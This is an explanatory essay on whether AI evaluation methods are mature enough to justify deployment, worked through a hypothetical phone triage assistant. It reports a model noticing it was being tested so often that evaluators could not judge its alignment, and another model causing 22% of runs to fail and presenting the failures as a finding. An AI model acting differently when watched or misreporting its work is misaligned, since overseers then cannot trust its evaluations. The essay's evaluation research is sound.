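# When AI evaluation methods are mature enough to justify deployment

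## What an evaluation must establish before people rely on a system

AI evaluation is the testing of artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do, how they behave and how often they go wrong. Developers, regulators and buyers use the results to decide whether a system should go into use. An *evaluation method* consists of the tasks given to the system, the conditions of the test, the way answers are scored, and the rule for drawing a conclusion from the score. A method is *mature* to the extent that there is evidence its results can support the decisions based on them. Maturity is a property of the method rather than the system, so whether a system passes or fails a test does not show whether the method is mature.

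### What a pass is worth

Anyone who bases a decision on a test therefore needs to know whether the system passed and whether the test would have shown it if the system were unfit. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) makes this distinction precise in *Severe Testing*. She counts data as evidence for a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. She calls that probability the severity with which the claim has passed.

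A pass on a severe test is much stronger evidence that a system is fit than a pass on a lenient one. Suppose fit systems pass a test 99 times in 100 and unfit systems pass it 95 times in 100. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is fit by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which barely changes them. If unfit systems pass only 5 times in 100, a pass multiplies the odds by about 20. This calculation is Bayesian, and the ratio is called the Bayes factor. Mayo criticizes Bayesian tests, but her approach and the Bayesian one agree in a case this simple. They disagree about whether it matters how the testers decided when to stop. The Bayes factor is the same whether they fixed the number of cases beforehand or kept testing until the results looked good. Mayo counts the second practice against the claim that the system is fit, because it makes a false pass more likely.

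A high score can come from a poor test, as happened with ReXVQA, a large benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) about chest X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the benchmark's public practice questions, with the X-rays removed. On the questions held back for testing, the model scored higher than all the leading image-reading models and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Without seeing any X-rays, it had picked up cues in the wording of the questions and patterns in how the benchmark was put together.

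The hospital has only the score, so it can't distinguish this model, which the researchers built to exploit the benchmark, from an ordinary model that might have earned the same score by using the images. Ordinary models can also get much of their accuracy without the images. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from four leading commercial models on six widely used benchmarks, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy.

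*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar check on two sets of medical questions named after the journals JAMA and NEJM. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 86.59 on the JAMA set with the images and 82.91 without them. On the NEJM set, its score fell from 80.89 to 67.56. Because the model was the same, the difference between the two drops must come largely from the questions, and the JAMA score is weaker evidence that a model can read an image. The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 answered 66% of these correctly with images and 38% without, still above the 20% expected from blind guessing.

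### A triage assistant

A hypothetical regional health line wants to use an AI triage assistant to talk to callers by phone and tell them whether they need emergency care. The error that matters most is telling a caller who needs emergency care to stay at home. The health line requires fewer than one such error per 10,000 emergency calls. This example raises common evaluation questions.

The *failure rate* is how often a system makes a specified harmful error, per use or per hour. Here it is errors per emergency call, because a rate over all calls can be misleading. If one call in twenty were an emergency, an assistant that told everyone to stay at home would give the right advice on 95% of calls but fail everyone who needed an ambulance.

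The *context of use* is the specified task, users, setting and degree of reliance for which someone wants approval. Advising adults, with a nurse checking each recommendation before the caller hears it, is a different context of use from advising the parents of infants with no nurse involved, and evidence for one does not count as evidence for the other. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same rule for outside verifiers, a type of body that several US states wrote into law in 2026. Under this rule, a finding should not carry over automatically to a different setting, workflow or group of users, and an updated model needs a fresh assessment.

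Within a context of use, the *operating profile* is the mix of inputs and conditions that actually occur. For a telephone service, this includes how many callers are over eighty, calling on behalf of someone else, on a bad line, or drunk. A *deployment gate* is a rule that nobody may put the system into use until stated evidence exists.

Suppose the developer tests the assistant on 500 cases from a medical textbook and it gets every one right. If the book describes every heart attack as causing "crushing" chest pain, a program that just searched for that word would have caught them all too. Real callers say they feel funny, or that it's probably indigestion. The perfect score therefore doesn't show whether an unfit assistant would have failed the test.

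A system evaluated with a sound method may still be unsafe. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) states that even when an organisation has enough trustworthy evidence to decide, it must still measure whether the system is safe.

### Nascent, maturing, mature

*We Need A ‘Science of Evals’*, a January 2024 post by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, is an early argument that AI evaluations ("evals") must mature before they can support major decisions. The post credits a 2023 survey with already calling for model evaluation to become its own discipline. Apollo Research argued that evaluation results at the time would not stand up in, say, a court case over a blocked product, because changing a prompt's formatting could by itself shift a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points.

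Apollo Research describes three stages, each with a parallel in aviation. In a *nascent* field, there are few or no agreed practices, and people are still defining terms and trying out procedures. Aviation was at this stage at the start of the twentieth century, when pioneers mainly worked on getting planes to fly reliably. In a *maturing* field, companies, academics, auditors and governments agree informally on good practice, but not firmly enough to base comprehensive laws on it. Aviation was at this stage from roughly 1920 to 1950, which includes the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944. A *mature* field has formal standards and statistical confidence estimates, and everyone knows in advance what follows from a given result. Aviation reached this stage after about 1960, when statistical analysis began to support the safety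 standards and regulators enforced more detailed rules.

A mature field should be able to answer six questions about an evaluation. Put to the test of the triage assistant, they look like this:

- What precisely does it measure? It might be the spotting of emergencies in phone calls, or only in tidy written summaries.
- How much of the possible input does it cover? One phrasing of each complaint covers very little.
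- How robust and general are the results? Performance may not hold for a caller who is panicking or who speaks little English.
- How can the testers make it repeatable, so that a rerun gives the same result?
- Does it support a statistical guarantee? Apollo Research's example is a bad outcome less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use, which happens to be the kind of statement the health line wants.
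- How accurately do results on the present system predict the behaviour of future ones? The developer will want to swap in a newer model before long.

This is a sketch, which Apollo Research offered as a call to action and not a solution. It applies to whole fields, whereas the health line has to apply to one method for one context of use. Apollo Research itself grants that parts of AI evaluation are at different stages, with work on fairness and bias further along than tests for dangerous capabilities. The aviation parallel also doesn't show that use begins only after maturity, since airlines carried paying passengers throughout the 1930s and 1940s, in what the post counts as the middle stage.

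Some of what Apollo Research asked for now exists. UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing advanced models, reports in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it writes down its methods, scoring and the expected form of its claims before it receives a model. It also keeps the tasks it uses to draw out a model's abilities separate from the tasks it scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines scattered recommendations into one framework that covers an evaluation from design to publication. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies medicine's standard experiment to AI.

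None of this has made the field ready for law. UK AISI thought the science "too nascent" for its own tests to certify a system as safe. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, still called AI evaluation an immature field, citing Apollo Research's post. Kalkar and colleagues, writing in November 2026, find that neither the standards nor the institutions for establishing that a method is valid exist yet. They also warn that evidence that an evaluator can apply a method properly is easily mistaken for evidence that the method supports the claim. On Apollo Research's scale, that puts the field somewhere early in the maturing stage, with shared practices but no formal standards.

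### What other industries had to build

Apollo Research describes what a mature field looks like. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three requirements from how the car, aircraft and medicine fields matured.

*Real-world applicability* means that the measurements reflect what happens in use. This requires testing before release and monitoring after it, because some harms only appear at scale. Weidinger and colleagues cite the heart muscle inflammation that followed some COVID-19 vaccinations. Reports to a national database revealed the problem, and the authorities issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Yet by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system. That is a serious omission for the health line, because a caller who misunderstands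 good advice can end up staying home during an emergency.

*Iterative refinement* means that people keep revising both the instrument and the idea of what it should measure. Car safety work first focused on drivers and drunkenness, then on how well the car protects its occupants in a crash, and in Europe it later added pedestrians and cyclists. The health line could similarly compare test scores with what later happened to callers, and revise the test where the two don't match.

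The remaining requirement is *institutions* with the money and powers to test, set standards and act on results. In the United States, the road-safety regulator that grew out of a 1966 law measured vehicle qualities such as handling and braking, and its monitoring led to the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s. Testing AI thoroughly is expensive too. One run of HELM, a Stanford suite of language-model tests, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours of processor time, whereas older language benchmarks ran on a laptop within a few hours.

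Applicability and refinement both depend partly on data from real use, which nobody has before launch. The health line therefore couldn't meet a requirement to have a fully refined method before its first call. But its developers can prepare to collect the data they will need. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that information about failures and operating conditions may be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the beginning, and concludes that developers should plan the measurements as part of designing the system.

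### Why a brake is easier

A brake does one thing, so engineers can list the speeds, loads and road surfaces it will meet, and use physics to predict how it will perform between the conditions they tested. A drug is harder to evaluate, because bodies differ and doctors prescribe drugs for purposes no trial examined, but it is still a known substance given at a known dose.

Generative AI is even less well defined because its designers deliberately leave its range of uses open. Weidinger and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for testers to decide what to measure, so they fall back on vague targets such as "general intelligence". The same input can also produce different outputs, and new risks can develop over long conversations. Specifying a context of use only partly reduces the openness, because the health line can restrict what the assistant is for but not what callers say to it.

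Small design choices, such as the warm manner a health line would very likely ask for, can also do damage that a standard test misses. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning (extra training for a purpose) made language models sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

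Some AI models can tell when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Singapore AISI recounts that when Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo Research concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment, that is, whether it really holds to the behaviour its makers intend. Apollo Research therefore couldn't say whether its tests would have revealed a problem.

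### The conditions

Before a health line lets an AI assistant advise callers, its staff need evidence that the test measures missed emergencies among callers like theirs, rather than skill at textbook cases. Repeating the test, or giving the transcripts to a different doctor, must produce much the same result. The test needs enough emergency calls to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000. It must also detect faults, including those that appear only when the model takes real calls. The evidence should be more rigorous when errors can do more harm, as in aviation. The evaluation must also show that accurate advice leaves callers better off, which medicine learned to check separately. The people who declare the method ready must be competent to judge it and independent of anyone who gains from a pass. If the method falls short on any of these requirements, someone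 must decide whether to delay the assistant or begin with limited use.

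## Whether the test measures what the decision depends on

Measurement specialists define validity as the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test result for a particular use, so the same test can be valid for one interpretation and not for another. The triage assistant's results on the 500 textbook cases may be good evidence that it knows which written descriptions are emergencies, but they are much weaker evidence that frightened people on the phone will get the right advice, which is what the health line needs to know.

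People can easily read more into a test result than the evidence supports. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) imagine an employer whose model accurately predicts how long employees will stay. Managers take a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject applicants with low forecasts automatically. The employer is assuming that the forecasts are accurate, that a low forecast indicates poor diligence, and that rejecting these applicants improves recruitment. The accuracy figures support only the first assumption, and only for people like those the employer has hired before, because nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed.

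Test designers traditionally sort evidence of validity into three kinds: content, criterion and construct. The health line needs all of them.

### Content validity

Content validity is the extent to which a test's tasks cover the job in sensible proportions. To show it, the health line would use a sample of real calls to list what its nurses deal with, then ask experienced nurses which test cases don't belong and what is missing. They would probably notice that the textbook has no callers who are drunk or ringing about a neighbour.

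They should also notice that a textbook case supplies all the relevant facts, while on the phone somebody has to ask for them. Mukundan and colleagues point out that if a recommendation depends on the patient's medication and nobody asked about it, the recommendation lacks a necessary premise, however well the system explains its recommendation. A test of complete written cases doesn't measure skill in deciding what to ask, which is a large part of triage.

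### Criterion validity

Criterion validity is how closely test results agree with an outcome that people accept as the standard. For the health line, the natural standard is whether the caller turned out to need emergency care. Staff could compare the assistant's advice with hospital records from the days after the call.

Hospital admission records are an imperfect measure of how ill people are, because admission also depends on free beds and on how far away the hospital is. Mukundan and colleagues cite a well-known case in which an algorithm used health spending as a measure of health need, although people with poor access to care spend less than equally ill people with better access.

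Outcomes may also be missing for the callers who matter most. The health line will find out what happened to people it sent to hospital, but it may hear nothing about those it told to stay at home, and all the missed emergencies are in that group. Staff would have to ring back a sample of these callers or trace them through other records, because more accurate hospital records wouldn't fill the gap.

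Complaints are a tempting substitute because nobody has to collect them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes the same temptation with driverless cars. Companies testing them in California had to report disengagements, when the automated system stopped driving. But each company chose its own routes and vehicles, so a low count could mean a good system or easy roads. Federal crash reports don't include the distance driven. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver compared their crash rate with human benchmarks, but its conclusion still depends on whether the human drivers faced similar roads and conditions. For the health line, ten complaints a month mean little without the number of emergency calls, and callers who never learn that the advice was wrong won't complain.

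### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure, rather than something else that produces the same score. In an extreme failure of construct validity, a text-only model beat radiologists at answering questions about X-rays it never saw.

More questions of the same type don't solve the problem, as Mukundan and colleagues show in a short proof. Let *o* stand for everything the testers observe and *z* for the hidden attribute they want to know about. The observations have some distribution *p(o)*. A theory about the hidden attribute adds a rule *q(z | o)*, which gives the probability of each hidden state given the observations. The joint distribution is then *p(o)q(z | o)*, and summing it over all values of *z* gives *p(o)* again, whichever rule we chose. Rival theories can therefore fit the observations equally well,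 even with unlimited data. For example, 1,000 reported cases in an epidemic could mean 10,000 infections of which doctors detected a tenth, or 2,000 infections of which they detected half. To decide between them, we need another kind of evidence, such as a survey that tests people at random.

Another 5,000 cases from the triage textbook wouldn't show whether an assistant recognises heart attacks or only reacts to the word "crushing". Fifty calls from people who are having heart attacks but never use the word would, as would calls from people who use it about a bad week at work. Evidence of construct validity consists largely of tests like these, in which the testers think of a way to score well without the ability being tested, then build cases where it would fail.

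Some AI tests do pass this kind of scrutiny. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition, its signs are visible in the photographs, and researchers can compare the system's results with eye specialists' gradings. In 2016, researchers showed that an algorithm agreed well with those gradings, which supports using it to detect the disease in photographs. Whether it should guide referrals at a particular clinic also depends on that clinic's patients, cameras and staff.

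### Good answers and good decisions

A test with realistic symptoms can still leave out the caller. Mukundan and colleagues summarise a preregistered, randomised study from Oxford, which Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in early 2026. The 1,298 participants tried to identify the relevant conditions and choose what to do across ten medical scenarios. Some had a language model to help them, while a control group used whatever they would normally use.

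The models did well when the researchers tested them alone, but people using them identified relevant conditions less accurately than the control group. The two groups' choices of what to do showed no statistically significant difference. The researchers found failures at several points in the conversation: people left out information, models misinterpreted what people wrote, and people didn't consistently follow relevant recommendations.

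Small losses at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of callers give the necessary facts, that the assistant interprets those facts correctly 95% of the time, and that 95% of callers then follow its advice. All three steps succeed in about 86% of calls (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A test that gives the assistant the facts and scores its answer measures only the second step.

The last step also shows a gap in the health line's own target, which counts only wrong advice. If the assistant says "go to hospital" and the caller misunderstands and stays at home, the call still counts as a success. The health line could meet its standard of 1 in 10,000 even if a larger share of callers stayed at home during an emergency.

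The Oxford result doesn't transfer directly to the health line. The participants were judging scenarios rather than their own symptoms, and the control group didn't have a triage nurse. The part of the study closest to triage, choosing what to do, showed neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm. The study's models are also older than today's leading ones, which may be better at drawing information out of people. But the models in the study already did well alone, so only a test with people, rather than higher scores without them, could show that newer models perform as well with users as they do alone.

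In a study that Mukundan and colleagues cite, doctors assessed 888 answers from four public chatbots to 222 patients' questions and judged between 5% and 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. This shows that chatbots can give dangerous advice, but not how often callers would receive it, because the questions were not a sample of routine use.

### Level on the index, apart at work

Buyers often compare models by their overall benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same in November 2026. Epoch also tried both models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when Epoch graded the work by hand, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in the comparison met the standard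 Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

The index matched Epoch's tasks for the previous versions of both models, but missed a large difference between their successors. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, averaged 65% in the October round, a month earlier. Their overall index scores were also close, at 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, according to *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee). Even for this pair, the overall scores didn't show that Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering, by 167 to 164.

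This is limited evidence about criterion validity, with Epoch's own standard as the criterion. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks, and Epoch both set and graded them. But an employer using the index to choose between these two models would have seen almost no difference, whereas Epoch found a substantial one.

Hong and colleagues explain that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model can do 65% of the job. The points a model misses may also be the hard ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which is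 a failure of construct validity. A triage assistant could likewise fail to send an ambulance the caller needs and still earn most of the points for the call by being polite, taking the caller's details and explaining itself clearly.

Realistic tasks are not enough if they come from a different job. *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks made with 14 specialist partners in fields such as chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it poor at software engineering. This need not contradict Epoch's ranking, since the two organisations want different work done. The health line cannot tell from either ranking which model will do better with its callers.

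Benchmarks can also be unsound for their stated purpose. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch had recently graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and that four others didn't provide enough information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to generalise from, but the results suggest that a buyer shouldn't assume somebody has already checked whether a benchmark is sound.

### Test what callers will use

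An AI product combines a model with standing instructions, search tools, filters and perhaps a person who checks the output, and changing any of these can change the result. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) note in *The Law of Evaluation* that memos from both the Biden and Trump administrations require US agencies to test consequential AI systems in realistic conditions before deploying them.

Before the November 2026 US elections, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on voting logistics. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that 14% of October's answers were wrong or outdated, including one in three from Anthropic's Claude and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface,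 which lets other companies' software send questions to the model without going through the public website. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the website.

Companies had made the same objection to an earlier round of tests. The testers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that experts had rated half the answers inaccurate, but acknowledged that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots. Anthropic said at the time that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*.

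The objection is sound for a voter who types a question into the website, and the non-profit was right to check the website as well. But a health line that builds its own phone service would probably buy the model through the developer interface. Safeguards that exist only on the public website wouldn't protect its callers, so the website results could mislead this buyer.

When Anthropic tried more than 600 prompts about the midterms, two Claude models searched the web on 92% and 95% of them. Testing these models with search turned off therefore means testing a different system. Anthropic's figures don't measure how often the answers were right.

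The nurse who checks the assistant's advice is part of the system too. If she reads an AI-written summary instead of listening to the call, her check can be no better than the summary. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 100 emergency-department visits in which GPT-4, now an old model, invented information in 42% of its summaries and left out something clinically relevant in 47%. The average potential harm was low, but if a summary turns a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy", the nurse has no reason to ask again. The health line should test the nurse, the summary and the assistant together, on calls where the assistant's advice is wrong.

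Buyers also need permission to test an AI product. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that nearly signed a licence that forbade any "test or review" of an AI platform. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations.

Testing the whole product still does not measure its effects on people. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) complain in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that evaluators almost everywhere examine what a system produces under controlled conditions and neglect what happens to the people who use it.

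### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose a document, the *Validity Case*, in which an institution sets out the evidence for each claim behind a consequential decision. The institution answers seven questions, listed here with what the health line might have to provide for each.

| Question | For the triage assistant |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | That the assistant sends adult callers who need emergency care to hospital, with a stated error rate and a nurse checking |
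| Do the observations support that meaning? | How doctors decided which test callers needed emergency care, and whose outcomes are missing |
| What could undermine the inference? | Tests for shortcuts, such as reacting to "crushing", and for questions the assistant never asked |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | Trials with people like the line's own callers, in their languages, on the phone |
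| What reliance is justified? | Advice that a nurse checks, with no claim about unsupervised use |
| Who must answer a challenge? | A named developer, a manager at the health line, and an assessor who can see the evidence |
| When must reliance change? | A new model, new types of caller or a cluster of missed emergencies, and a named person who can suspend the service |

The answers lead to one of four findings. If the claim has no clear meaning, as with "the assistant has sound medical judgement", the institution must reword or withdraw it. If the claim is clear but there is too little evidence for it, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may go ahead with that use only. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the service and reconsider past decisions, which for a health line could mean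 ringing people back.

Much of this has precedent. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of high-risk systems to address their assumptions about what the data measure, and voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, covers several types of validity. The new proposal ties such requirements to a specific claim and sets out the consequences if the evidence for that claim fails. It also forbids averaging, so strong evidence on one question can't hide a serious weakness on another.

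For now, the Validity Case is best thought of as a good list of questions. It doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, because Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold and leave the assessor to justify the standard in each case. They also say that nobody has yet shown that assessors would reach consistent conclusions, and that a completed template alone provides no assurance.

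### When a cheap test can stand in

The obvious objection to testing with real people is that it is slow and expensive. Developers release new models every few months, and a health line can't repeat a study of 1,298 people after every update. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that grading real work takes more effort than running most benchmarks.

Realistic tests needn't involve real emergencies. The Oxford participants judged scenarios, so nobody's health depended on the answers. The health line could similarly give volunteers a set of symptoms and have them ring the assistant.

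A cheap test can also rule systems out before anyone has checked how well it predicts performance on calls. An assistant that misses heart attacks in clear written cases is unlikely to do better with a confused caller, so the health line can reject it without running the realistic test. An assistant that passes still has to take the realistic test.

Accepting a pass on the cheaper test in place of the realistic test requires a study that runs both on the same systems. The health line might take a dozen versions of the assistant, including some that its developers have deliberately made worse, and test each on the written cases and the volunteers' calls. It would use some versions to work out how the written score relates to missed emergencies on the phone. It would then decide how large an error it could accept before predicting the results for the remaining versions. Ranking the versions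 correctly wouldn't be enough, because the health line has to know whether an assistant meets its standard, and even the highest-ranked version may not meet it.

A strong correlation between the two tests can still mislead. Mukundan and colleagues use a standard formula to show why. Suppose performance on calls depends on skill with written cases, X₁, and skill at questioning callers, X₂, with true effects β₁ and β₂. Someone who measures only the written skill will see an apparent effect of

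b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁).

The fraction is how much questioning skill tends to rise with each extra point of written skill. It is positive because models that are better at one tend to be better at the other. Suppose β₁ is 0.1, β₂ is 0.8 and the fraction is 0.5. Each extra point on the written test then goes with 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5 extra points on calls. If a developer drills the assistant on written cases and raises that score by ten points without improving its questioning, the health line will expect a gain of five points on calls, but the actual gain will be 0.1 × 10 = 1 point.

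The written test is therefore a reasonable substitute only while the two skills remain linked. It may be enough for small updates to an assistant that has already been through the realistic test, provided the developer hasn't trained the assistant to do well on the written one. The realistic test with volunteers would need repeating if the underlying model or the group of callers changed, or if the nurse were removed. Medical researchers have long used such substitutes, called surrogate endpoints, some of which have failed badly.

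The same check applies when a second language model plays the caller. This method costs little and can run overnight, but a simulated caller may volunteer facts that a real one would leave out, and such omissions were among the failures in the Oxford study. Replaying recordings of old calls has a different weakness, since the callers were answering a nurse's questions and can't answer the assistant's. The health line should compare results from either method with those from people on the phone before relying on it.

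## Whether repeated tests and different raters agree

The *reliability* of a test is the degree to which it gives the same result when it is repeated or when the rater or laboratory changes. Suppose volunteers with scripted symptoms ring the triage assistant on Monday and it gives 2% of them unsafe advice, but when they repeat the exercise on Tuesday the figure is 4%. Until the health line knows why the results differ, it can't tell whether a lower figure for a new version reflects an improvement or chance.

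*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes two ways of repeating a test. Running the same prompt again checks whether the computation repeats. Changing the wording, the order of the answers or the earlier conversation checks whether the result depends on choices that shouldn't matter. The health line needs both checks, since callers describe a stroke in different words.

### The wording of the question

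The 76-point effect of prompt formatting that Apollo Research cited comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers changed details such as spacing and capital letters in the prompts for 53 tasks, without changing what the prompts meant. The 76-point effect was the most extreme case, from LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of the time. The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was much smaller, at 7.5 points.

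Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions in twelve wordings. Under the usual automatic scoring, the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2, on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the wordings. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. But human graders found that on 27% of the questions they checked, at least one wording changed whether the answer was right. So even when average accuracy is steady, whether a caller gets the right answer can still depend on how the question is worded.

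Newer models are less sensitive to wording, but it still affects them. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray characters, extra context and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks, and recorded the worst drop in accuracy for each type of change. These drops averaged 2.6 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting. They are better compared with the 2023 median of 7.5 than with 76, though even that comparison is rough because the two studies changed different things. In *Brittlebench*, a single type of change still altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

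Damage to individual words, such as typos and split words, caused the largest drops, 6.5 points for Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. This matters for a phone service if the assistant works from an automatic transcript, which will contain many mangled words. Both companies have since released newer models, so the health line would have to repeat the measurement on the model it buys.

### The same prompt twice

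Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero a model should in theory always give the same answer. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI agents (models that carry out a task in many steps) ten times each on the same 500 software repairs. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, partly because of rounding and the way servers process requests in batches. If a developer tests an update only once and reports a two-point improvement, the difference may be due to chance.

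Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend two measures of consistency. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent solved a task in *c* of *m* runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. Suppose the triage assistant recognises a particular stroke in 8 of 10 runs. Any five of those runs must include at least one success, so pass@5 is 100%. But pass^5 is C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 56/252, or 22%. One of the software agents solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% on all five.

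A caller having a stroke gets one attempt, so the at-least-once figure is not useful to the health line. If staff tested the stroke case only once, the assistant would probably pass, and they would miss a fault that affects one in five such callers.

A model's results can be consistent but poor. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. Two other models, Opus and Qwen, each scored 0.80 in their best run, but Qwen's scores varied widely and it reached 0.80 only once.

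### Simulated callers

When a language model plays the caller, results also vary with the choice of model. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' success rates on customer-service tasks moved by up to 9 points when a different model played the customer. The researchers also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do the tasks. The simulations underestimated agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a health line that relied on them could be most wrong about callers whom services already tend to understand badly.

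*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start than people did and pushed back less when the conversation went wrong. Afterwards, they often rated the agent more generously.

Telling the simulator to be less forthcoming may not be enough. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk, and told each simulated user how openly to talk. When clinicians read the conversations, only 36.5% of their ratings matched the intended level of openness. The health line should have nurses read a sample of simulated calls before anyone scores the assistant on them.

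### Agreement beyond chance

After the call, someone has to decide whether the advice was safe. Suppose two doctors review the same 100 calls and each marks five as unsafe, with no overlap. They agree on 90 calls, which is no better than chance. Two people who each picked five calls at random would agree on about 90.5, because 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *Po* is the observed agreement and *Pe* the agreement expected by chance, then

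κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these doctors are useless as a check on each other. Krippendorff's alpha has the same scale and can handle more raters, missing ratings and ordered categories. For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers.

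Many papers leave these statistics out. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Five of those 26 had no ratings of their own to check, which leaves 21 of 50. Caban also judged that about 80% of the 55 used an unsuitable or incomplete measure or none at all. This figure is less certain, because Caban and three AI models coded the same papers and their results ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different failings, so neither figure is an estimate for the whole field.

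Caban proposes requiring a higher alpha when the consequences are greater: at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 when the score decides whether a system goes into use. Caban acknowledges that, by this standard, agreement of 0.55 on the 80% figure would be too low even for exploratory work. These thresholds are conventions, and no experiment shows that decisions become sound at 0.80.

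### Three psychiatrists

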